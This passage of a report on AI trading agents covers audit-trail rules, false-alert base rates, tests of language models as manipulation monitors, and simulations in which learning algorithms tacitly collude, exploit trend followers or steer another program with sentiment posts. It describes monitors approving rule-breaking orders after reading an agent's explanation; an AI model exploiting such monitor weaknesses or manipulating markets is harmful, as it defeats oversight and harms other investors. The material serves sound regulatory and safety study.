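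The proposal also limits how precisely anyone can reconstruct events. According to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), firms would have to keep most clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time. Two firms' clocks could then differ by up to 100 milliseconds, so if two orders reached different firms 60 milliseconds apart, no one could tell from the time stamps alone which came first. This hardly matters for a language model that takes seconds to respond, but it could matter in a front-running case against a fast algorithm.

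The CAT does not cover futures or cryptocurrencies. Each futures exchange keeps its own audit trail and does its own surveillance under CFTC oversight. If an agent placed false orders in a stock-index future to move the price of a fund that tracks the same index, the orders would be recorded in one system and the profitable trade in another.

The European Union relies more on reports from firms. Article 16 of the Market Abuse Regulation requires trading venues, and firms that professionally arrange or execute trades, to monitor for manipulation and insider dealing. When they reasonably suspect either, they must send the national authority a suspicious transaction and order report without delay. The duty covers orders that never traded, and the firm does not have to prove intent. The detailed rules require "an appropriate level of human analysis", so a firm cannot rely on software alone. Firms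 must record why they did or did not report each case they examined, and must not tip off the suspect. The nearest American equivalent is the suspicious activity report, which brokers file with the Treasury Department under anti-money-laundering law.

### From an alert to a case

An alert is only a reason to look at an account. In the episode at 10:00, an account bid for 3,000 shares, sold 200 and cancelled the bids a second later. An analyst would replay the order book and check whether the account had done this before. If it had happened only once, the analyst would probably close the alert and note the reason.

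If it had happened forty times in a month, the regulator would ask the broker for the customer's identity, other positions and explanation. The market maker could answer with its fund trades, and the inquiry would probably end there. If the spoofer had no good answer, investigators would pass the file to enforcement lawyers, who would decide whether to settle, bring a case or drop it.

An AI agent causes the most trouble when a regulator asks for an explanation. A human trader can say why she cancelled her orders, but a retail customer whose agent placed the orders may not have known about them until the regulator's letter arrived.

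### Why most alerts are false

Manipulation is rare, so even a fairly accurate detector mostly flags honest traders. Suppose that 1,000,000 order sequences include 100 manipulative ones. A detector that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest raises 90 true alerts and 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 false ones. Fewer than one alert in a hundred is true. At ten minutes per alert, an analyst would need about 1,680 hours, most of a working year, to find the 90 true ones.

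In general, if π is the share of sequences that are manipulative, *t* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of honest sequences that it flags, then

share of alerts that are true = π*t* / [π*t* + (1 − π)*f*]

Catching all manipulation (*t* = 100%) raises the share of true alerts only from 0.9% to 1.0%, whereas lowering *f* from 1% to 0.01% raises it to 47%. Byrd's detector raised 36 false alerts on roughly half a million honest sequences. At that rate, it would flag about 70 honest sequences in a million, and about four in ten of its alerts would still be false.

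Counting alerts by account can help more than improving the detector. Suppose the million sequences come from 10,000 accounts with 100 each, and five of them produced all the manipulation, with 20 manipulative sequences each. Each of the five would have about 19 alerts. An honest account would have one on average, and if false alerts occurred at random, almost no honest account would reach ten. An analyst who reviewed only accounts with at least ten alerts would have about five to review.

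False alerts follow patterns. A market maker that hedges fund trades in the same way every day will set off the same alert every day. An analyst can check that pattern once and then exempt it, but only for as long as the business stays the same. Agents could make exemptions harder to maintain, because a new model version may change the trading of thousands of accounts overnight, and their false alerts would then all increase at the same time.

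### Language models as monitors

A language model could do some of the first review because it can read an account's record and describe what looks suspicious. Luo and colleagues tested this with ReguBench, the monitoring half of their ReguSim study. A program generated 225 trading scenarios covering wash trading, spoofing, churning, pump and dump (buying an asset, driving up its price and selling to latecomers) and marking the close (trading near the end of a period to move the closing price). The researchers marked 900 records from these scenarios, half of them manipulative. For each one, the model received the marked record and up to four records on either side, with times, account codes, prices, quantities and any available order status.

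In one example, an account had offered 1,856 shares and then cancelled the order. It cancelled seven large orders in the nine-record window, and its only two completed orders were for 49 and 52 shares. All four models correctly identified spoofing. In another example, an account bought 29 shares and then sold 39, while a different account in nearby records kept buying and selling 300 at a time. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable cleared the first account, but Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash flagged it for wash trading.

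Luo and colleagues scored the monitors by F1, which combines two measures. Precision, *P*, is the share of alerts that are true, and recall, *R*, is the share of manipulative records that the monitor flags. Then

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If a monitor flags 12 records, including eight of the ten manipulative ones, its precision is 67%, its recall is 80% and its F1 is 73%. Each figure in the table is an average over groups of 20 records, so the F1 column cannot be calculated exactly from the precision and recall columns.

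| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 on spoofing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.6% | 70.9% | 60.6% | 80.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61.6% | 76.7% | 62.4% | 75.9% |
| Claude Fable | 75.1% | 75.3% | 70.0% | 83.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5% | 91.7% | 70.9% | 74.9% |
| Hand-written rules | 79.7% | 72.2% | 70.0% | 83.4% |
| Trained classifier | 90.4% | 90.4% | 89.2% | 100.0% |

These scores are worse than they look. Because half the records were manipulative, a monitor that flagged every record would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.7%. That F1 is higher than Astra's or DeepSeek's and only about four points below Claude Fable's and Kimi's. Astra and DeepSeek were still more useful than such a monitor, because F1 doesn't count honest records that are correctly cleared.

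The test also doesn't show the base-rate problem, which is that even a low false-positive rate produces many false alerts when nearly all trading is honest. Judging by their precision and recall, Claude Fable flagged roughly a quarter of the honest records and Kimi about six in ten. Even the trained classifier flagged about one in ten, which would mean some 100,000 false alerts in a million honest sequences. The real number should be lower, because honest records in the test could closely resemble manipulative ones, and most ordinary trading doesn't. Still, none of these monitors could search a whole market unaided. A language model could more plausibly give a second review to alerts that a cheaper program has already selected.

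The trained classifier was a logistic regression, a simple statistical method that adds up weighted evidence. It used 17 features calculated from the same nine records the language models saw. Luo and colleagues trained it on 900 labeled records from other scenarios by the same generator, which gave it an advantage over the language models, which got no examples. Its perfect score on spoofing mostly shows that it learned to recognize the large cancelled orders the generator uses to represent spoofing. It would probably flag the hedging market maker too. For a familiar pattern with plenty of labeled cases, a firm should probably try such a classifier before paying for a language model. The result is much less informative about tactics nobody has labeled yet.

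Replacing account names that hinted at each trader's role with neutral codes lowered F1 by 8 points for Astra, 10 for Kimi, 13.5 for Claude Fable and 18 for DeepSeek, although the trades were identical. A broker may legitimately tell a monitor that an account belongs to a market maker, since this is evidence about the account's orders. But anyone testing a monitor should first remove labels that reveal the answer.

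Calculating the 17 features for the models did not reliably help, and Claude Fable's score fell by 3.5 points. One rearrangement of the prompt, with the same evidence and task, lowered Claude Fable's F1 by eight points, and another raised it by two.

### When the monitor reads the trader's excuse

A monitor of AI agents can also read the reasons they give for their orders, and Luo and colleagues tested whether this helps. They took 256 orders that the older model DeepSeek V4 Pro had placed in their trading simulator, half of which the simulator had rejected. Other models judged whether each order was allowed. These models always saw the rules, the account and the order, and in some versions of the test they also saw the trader's explanation.

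Claude Fable accepted 8 of the 128 bad orders when it saw no explanation and 19 when it did. With the explanation and an instruction to check the order explicitly, it accepted two. It didn't reject any good orders in any of these versions, so it had not simply become stricter. For the other three monitors, neither the explanation nor the instruction had a clear effect.

All the wrongly accepted orders broke limits on leverage or on the account's cash and holdings. None broke the price band or the resale ban. The monitors thus failed mostly where they had to do arithmetic on the account, which was also a common weakness of the agents in the month of paper trading. All four monitors made fewer errors when shown the simulator's verdict, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash still approved 14% of the orders it was told the simulator had rejected.

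An agent's explanation therefore needs an independent check. For a numerical limit, a program should determine whether the agent broke it, and no language model is needed. For a pattern such as layering, a monitor can judge the orders before it sees the agent's reasons and then check each reason against other records.

### What an agent's log adds to the order record

A regulator can see in the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) that an account bid for 3,000 shares and then cancelled, but not what information the agent had or what its owner had asked for. European order records include a code for the person or algorithm that made an investment decision inside an investment firm, but the code doesn't cover a retail customer's agent, which decides outside the firm. The agent's log can supply the missing information if it contains enough detail to check the agent's explanation of the order.

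| Part of the log | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|
| The customer's instructions and the developer's prompt | Whether anyone requested or prohibited the conduct |
| The full context before each decision | Whether the agent had seen a client's pending order |
| Tool calls and the replies | Whether the fund position the agent cited was real |
| Every order attempted, with the gate's response | Whether the agent corrected a rejected order or split it up |
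| The stated reason, saved before the order leaves | Whether the explanation came before the trade |
| Model version, settings and available tools | Whether a later test uses the same agent |
| The broker's order numbers | Which market orders belong to which decision |

Luo and colleagues likewise separate an agent's stated reasoning, its attempted order, the simulator's decision and the monitor's evidence. If a log mixed them, a reviewer could mistake the agent's claim that "this order complies" for the result of a check.

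The software around the agent should write the log, because an agent that keeps its own record can leave things out. A simple way to expose later changes is for each entry to include a hash (a short code calculated from data) of the previous entry. Anyone who alters an old entry must recalculate every later hash, and will be caught if an outside party holds a copy of a recent hash. The log must also contain the model's output. Luo and colleagues note that repeating the same requests may not reproduce the original answers, so a reviewer cannot recover a missing explanation by running the agent again.

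A large company should be able to store the logs without serious difficulty. Even at 100 kilobytes for each of the almost 30 million daily tool uses on Robinhood, they would take up about three terabytes a day. The retention period is more of a problem. The judgment against the Mizuho traders came nine years after their trades, while European firms generally have to keep order records for five years.

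When a customer connects an outside agent, the broker and the AI company may each hold part of the log. They could use the same identifier for each decision so that a regulator could combine the two parts. None of the American rules described so far clearly requires an AI company that is not a broker to keep its part.

Sending every log to a central database would be hard to defend so soon after the SEC took customers' names out of the CAT, since a conversation about someone's savings can reveal far more than a name. The blue-sheet system is a better model. Companies would keep the logs, and a regulator with a specific reason would ask for the relevant part.

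### Regulators' own AI

Kurshan and colleagues propose dividing the monitoring of financial AI into four layers. Modules beside each model would check its behavior within milliseconds. The firm would run another layer to enforce its own policies and the law of each jurisdiction. Regulators would host agents that receive anonymized data from many firms and look for patterns no single firm can see. Independent auditors would run the fourth. An agent could also have less freedom in riskier conditions, where it would need a person's approval.

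They illustrate the design with a case of spoofing that emerges among several trading agents. In the 10:00 episode, the module beside the model might detect the unusually large bids, the firm could compare them with the fund's position, and the regulator's agent could find the same pattern at other brokers. The agent could do this with anonymized data, but the regulator would still have to ask the firms for the underlying accounts and logs.

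Multiple layers, like multiple detectors, help only if they make different mistakes. Kurshan and colleagues warn that financial firms depend on a few outside suppliers of models. They recommend varied components under independent control, partly so that an attacker who takes over some of them cannot disable the rest. ReguBench suggests another reason for variety, since a simple classifier found manipulation that the language models missed. But each layer also raises its own false alerts, so Kurshan and colleagues' design would need a way to combine alerts before they reach a person.

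American regulators have begun to build such tools. In October 2026 the CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, said the agency was developing AI to police its markets, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*. *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*, also from Law360, reports that he promised a "grounded" approach to agents, mindful of their risks, and asked the industry how the CFTC should respond to AI in derivatives markets.

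The CFTC may struggle to use what its software finds. NPR's *As crypto and prediction markets expand, their regulator shrinks* (2026) reports that, compared with its averages over the previous decade, the agency had 21% fewer staff at the end of 2025 and brought nearly 80% fewer enforcement actions that year. Part of the drop in enforcement may reflect a change of policy, since a former CFTC enforcement lawyer told NPR that the Trump administration had campaigned on being friendlier to the crypto industry. Good software could remove most of the 9,999 false alerts in the example above, but for the 90 true ones, investigators would still need to obtain the logs, question the customers and establish what they intended.

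## Market harm that no single agent's rules forbid

An agent could obey every rule described so far and still help to damage a market, because most of those rules cover only one trader's conduct at a time. Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten liquidity (other traders' readiness to buy and sell near the current price). Hall had given a similar warning in a 2024 speech, adding that heads of trading would have to answer for any harm, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*. Holding them responsible is workable when one firm's agent misbehaves, but less so when the harm comes from the combined orders of many firms' agents.

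### Many small orders in the same direction

Suppose *N* agents each buy or sell *q* dollars of a stock, with either choice equally likely, and let ρ be the correlation between any two agents' choices. The typical gap between total purchases and total sales (its standard deviation) is

*q* × √(*N* × [1 + (*N* − 1) × ρ])

Robinhood had about 150,000 agentic accounts in September. If that many agents each trade $1,000 and choose independently, the typical gap is about $387,000. If the correlation ρ between their choices is 0.01, the gap is about $15 million, enough to move a small company's stock price substantially. At that correlation, two agents make the same choice only 50.5% of the time, instead of 50%. An auditor comparing two agents would need about 78,500 decisions to detect this difference reliably, and would find nothing improper in either agent's orders.

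Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Financial Policy Committee's November assessment examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information, a behavior central bankers call herding.

Liquidity can disappear in the same way. If ten market makers each bid for 300 shares and all lawfully cancel on the same bad news, 3,000 shares of demand vanish together, and the next seller must accept whatever lower bids remain. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) derives a formula for the point at which market making collapses. It also finds hysteresis, meaning that restoring the conditions just before the collapse is not enough to bring the market makers back.

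### Traders that learn to hold back

Collusion is a harder case for a specification, because agents can collude by trading less. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market in which a few speculators learn something about an asset's value before others do. The other participants are a market maker, long-term investors who ignore this information, and "noise traders", who buy and sell for unrelated reasons. Hao Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, describes the set-up as an endlessly repeated version of Albert Kyle's standard 1985 model. The researchers replaced the speculators with Q-learning algorithms, the same form of RL that Byrd used for his spoofing agent.

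In an invented example of what the speculators have to gain, two of them learn that a stock trading at $20.00 is worth $20.12. Every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by one cent, and both pay the final price.

| | Shares each buys | Final price | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4,000 | $20.08 | $160 |
| Both hold back | 3,000 | $20.06 | $180 |
| Only one holds back | 4,500 and 3,000 | $20.075 | $202.50 and $135 |

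Holding back is better for the pair, but each has an incentive to buy more. Holding back also makes the market worse for everyone else. The price reflects half of the good news instead of two thirds, and sellers receive two cents less per share.

In their experiments, Dou, Goldstein and Ji compared the algorithms' profits with those of competing speculators and of a perfect cartel. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) reports that profits were collusive over a wide range of conditions, when there was little noise trading and when there was a lot, but not in between. Different mechanisms produced the collusive profits in the two cases.

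With little noise, the algorithms learned a price-trigger strategy. They could not see each other's orders, but they could detect cheating from the price. In the example, if the price ends at $20.075 instead of $20.06, somebody bought more than 3,000 shares, and the others respond by trading aggressively. The cheat gains $22.50 once and then loses $20 in every round of competition that follows, so two rounds of retaliation make cheating unprofitable. According to the January 2025 version of the paper, this mechanism also requires many investors who ignore the information.

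When there is a lot of noise, no algorithm can identify who cheated, and collusive profits come from a learning flaw that the researchers call over-pruning. Goldstein calls this flaw "artificial stupidity" and the price-trigger strategy "artificial intelligence". Suppose random trades move the price 20 cents against the speculators, so that an order for 4,500 shares loses $900 and one for 3,000 loses $600. If an algorithm gives its latest result a weight of one tenth, the $900 loss lowers its estimate for the larger order by $90, much more than that order's $22.50 advantage. The algorithm then avoids the larger order, and because it experiments less over time, it may never correct the mistake. It does correct overestimates, because it keeps choosing the order it has overestimated.

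### Why collusion law needs an agreement

The main American ban on collusion, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, covers contracts, combinations and conspiracies. Rivals do not break it if they keep prices high merely by watching what the others do. European law also covers "concerted practices", which need no formal agreement, but it too lets a firm adapt independently to its competitors. Collusion law therefore uses agreement as manipulation law uses intent, to separate forbidden conduct from lawful conduct that looks identical. For example, a speculator might buy 3,000 shares because it is colluding or because it is cautious.

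Goldstein explains that regulators look for communication or intent because they doubt that human traders could sustain collusion without it, but the algorithms in his experiments neither communicated nor intended to collude.

Aaron Brown objects to calling this collusion. In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), he counts 322 uses of variants of the word in a 44-page paper whose abstract denies any "agreement, communication, or intent". He asks how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement. His objection seems right as a reading of the law, and it is a good reason not to treat the firms as conspirators. But the seller in the example still gets $20.06 instead of $20.08, whether or not this is called collusion.

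A rule for the individual agent is hard to write. No regulator could sensibly require traders to buy more whenever it would be profitable, since large investors routinely limit their orders to avoid moving the price. A ban on retaliation is more precise, and a developer could test for retaliation by forcing one algorithm to buy 4,500 shares for a round and checking whether the others become more aggressive afterward. The functional test of intent described earlier would also work, because an agent that held back only to avoid retaliation would buy 4,500 if its rivals' future orders were guaranteed to stay the same. Neither test would catch over-pruning, because an over-pruned agent holds back only because it undervalues larger orders.

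### Planning to exploit trend followers

The algorithms in the collusion study react to past results. In a follow-up, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), the same researchers used algorithms that can also anticipate how today's trade will change tomorrow's market. They added investors who buy because the price has risen and sell because it has fallen. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (October 2026) identifies these trend followers as the investors the speculators could manipulate.

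Suppose good news raises a stock's value from $20.00 to $20.10. Competing speculators would stop buying at about $20.10. The planning algorithms buy more, perhaps taking the price to $20.15. Trend followers push it to $20.30, and the algorithms sell to them as the price falls back. The same scheme works in reverse after bad news.

Creating and exploiting a bubble takes more coordination than holding back. Once the price is high, each speculator has an incentive to sell before the others do. And if one of them doesn't join in at the start, no bubble forms, so the others have little means of punishing it. The algorithms nevertheless learned a more elaborate set of price triggers that kept them coordinated, again without communicating. When trend following was strong, they settled on bubble strategies of this kind.

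Conduct rules come closer to covering this scheme than to covering restraint. The European Commission's list of manipulative practices includes "momentum ignition", trading to start or extend a trend and then profit from the people who follow it. An auditor could recognize a single large trader doing this. But with several speculators, each one's purchases might be too small to start a trend, and each could point out that the stock really had become more valuable.

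### A pump and dump that nobody planned

Byrd's *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* describes the RL trader mentioned earlier that also controlled a language model. His later conference paper is titled *The Accidental Pump and Dump* (2025).

Byrd replayed five days of real Nasdaq orders for eight stocks and one fund. About every 30 seconds, an RL trader chose two numbers. One set how much to buy or sell, and the other, between −1 and 1, set the mood of a social media post written by a small language model. The trader was rewarded according to the change in its portfolio's value and had no information about what either number did. A second program traded about once a minute based on the mood of a sample of recent posts, assuming that cheerful posts precede rising prices.

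When the RL trader's posts reached the second program, the trader's average profit rose from about $533 a day to $803, with gains in seven of the nine assets. Byrd concludes that the trader learned to steer the other program. But the second program's average loss rose only from about $17 to $20, so most of the extra $270 must have come from elsewhere, presumably from the replayed orders, which cannot react to anything. Results also varied by thousands of dollars between runs, with only 20 runs per asset, so part of the improvement may be chance. The second program was also an easy target because it could not learn to distrust the posts, and Byrd suggests replacing it with one that can.

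For a system like Byrd's, a specification could forbid an agent to post about anything it trades. That rule doesn't help if the agent that posts and the agents that trade belong to different people. One customer's agent might write an enthusiastic post about a stock because its owner wants more followers, and a thousand other customers' agents might read it and buy, pushing up the price. If the first customer owns the stock and sells at the higher price, the result resembles a pump and dump, even though nobody lied or planned it.

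### How far to trust the simulations

There are good reasons to doubt that real markets will behave like this soon. Hall himself told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. The Bank sounds more worried in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), which notes that recent incidents have illustrated the difficulty of controlling both individual agents and "multi-agent dynamics". But it connects these incidents mainly to cyber and operational risks, not to trading. Klement (2026), in *The downside of AI for investment analysis*, points out that AI-driven investing is not yet a major share of market activity.

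These dangers are not new. De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann showed decades ago that rational speculators can profit by amplifying the trades of trend followers, and the Flash Crash of 2010 happened long before language models could trade. The planning study adds that several programs can learn such a strategy together.

Some simulations also build in much of the behavior they report. *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (2026) represents trend chasing and wash trading by rewarding agents for following momentum and for trading a lot, so this behavior is to be expected. The collusion study is more convincing, since its algorithms were rewarded only for profit. Goldstein is too confident in arguing that such results should carry over to real markets because algorithms, unlike human subjects, do not know whether they are in a laboratory. His speculators faced the same few rivals in the same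 market until their behavior settled, whereas real traders come and go. Firms would also have a strong incentive to fix an over-pruning algorithm, because it forgoes profit.

The implications for LLM agents are even less clear, because these agents do not learn by updating a table of profits and may well recognize an artificial market. Evidence about people is also an uncertain guide to their behavior, as the title of *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) indicates.

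### Remedies for a whole market

Regulators should probably start with market-wide stress tests, which can produce evidence without restricting anyone. In April the Bank of England told lawmakers that it was using scenario analysis and simulations to study AI risks, especially herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). A regulator could give every broker and AI company the same scenario, such as a false report that sends a stock down 15%, and ask what their agents would do. Adding up the answers would reveal an imbalance that no firm could see alone. The regulator would then have to give the agents the resulting price and ask again, since the second wave of selling may be larger than the first. It would also have to repeat the test when popular models change.

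Regulators can watch real prices as well. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* argues that they need statistics that follow prices through time, such as the variance ratio. Over ten minutes, this is

variance of ten-minute price changes / (10 × variance of one-minute price changes)

If each minute's change is independent of the last, the ratio is about 1. If it rises to 1.5, prices are trending, perhaps because agents are following each other. The ratio cannot show who is responsible for the trend, or whether it is a justified response to news.

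Limiting how many agents share a model addresses herding more directly. In the example with 150,000 agents, if choices are correlated only between agents that use the same model, dividing the agents equally among four models would cut the typical gap from $15 million to $7.5 million. The real benefit would be smaller, because different models are given the same news and trained on much the same text. Two agents on different models will also sell together if both have instructions to sell after a 5% loss. A regulator that capped a model's share of the market would also force some customers to use a worse model.

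Changes to market design could work without anyone having to judge an agent's conduct, but they are easy to get wrong. A batch auction collects orders for a short time and fills them at a single price, which makes speed less valuable and gives market makers less reason to withdraw. But orders in Kyle's model already trade at a single price in each round, so batching alone would probably not prevent the collusion that Dou, Goldstein and Ji found. Making prices noisier would weaken price triggers by hiding cheating, but too much noise leads to over-pruning. MiFID II requires firms whose algorithms act as market makers to keep quoting for much of the trading day, but exempts them in exceptional circumstances, when other traders most need the quotes.

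The Bank is also considering emergency measures. Deputy governor Sarah Breeden indicated in June that containing AI's risks may require more sophisticated regulation (The Next Web, 2026). Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) describes one option. A switch that stopped every agent would halt the selling, but it would remove any bids the agents were supplying and could leave hedges half finished. Traders who expected the Bank to use it would have a reason to sell sooner.
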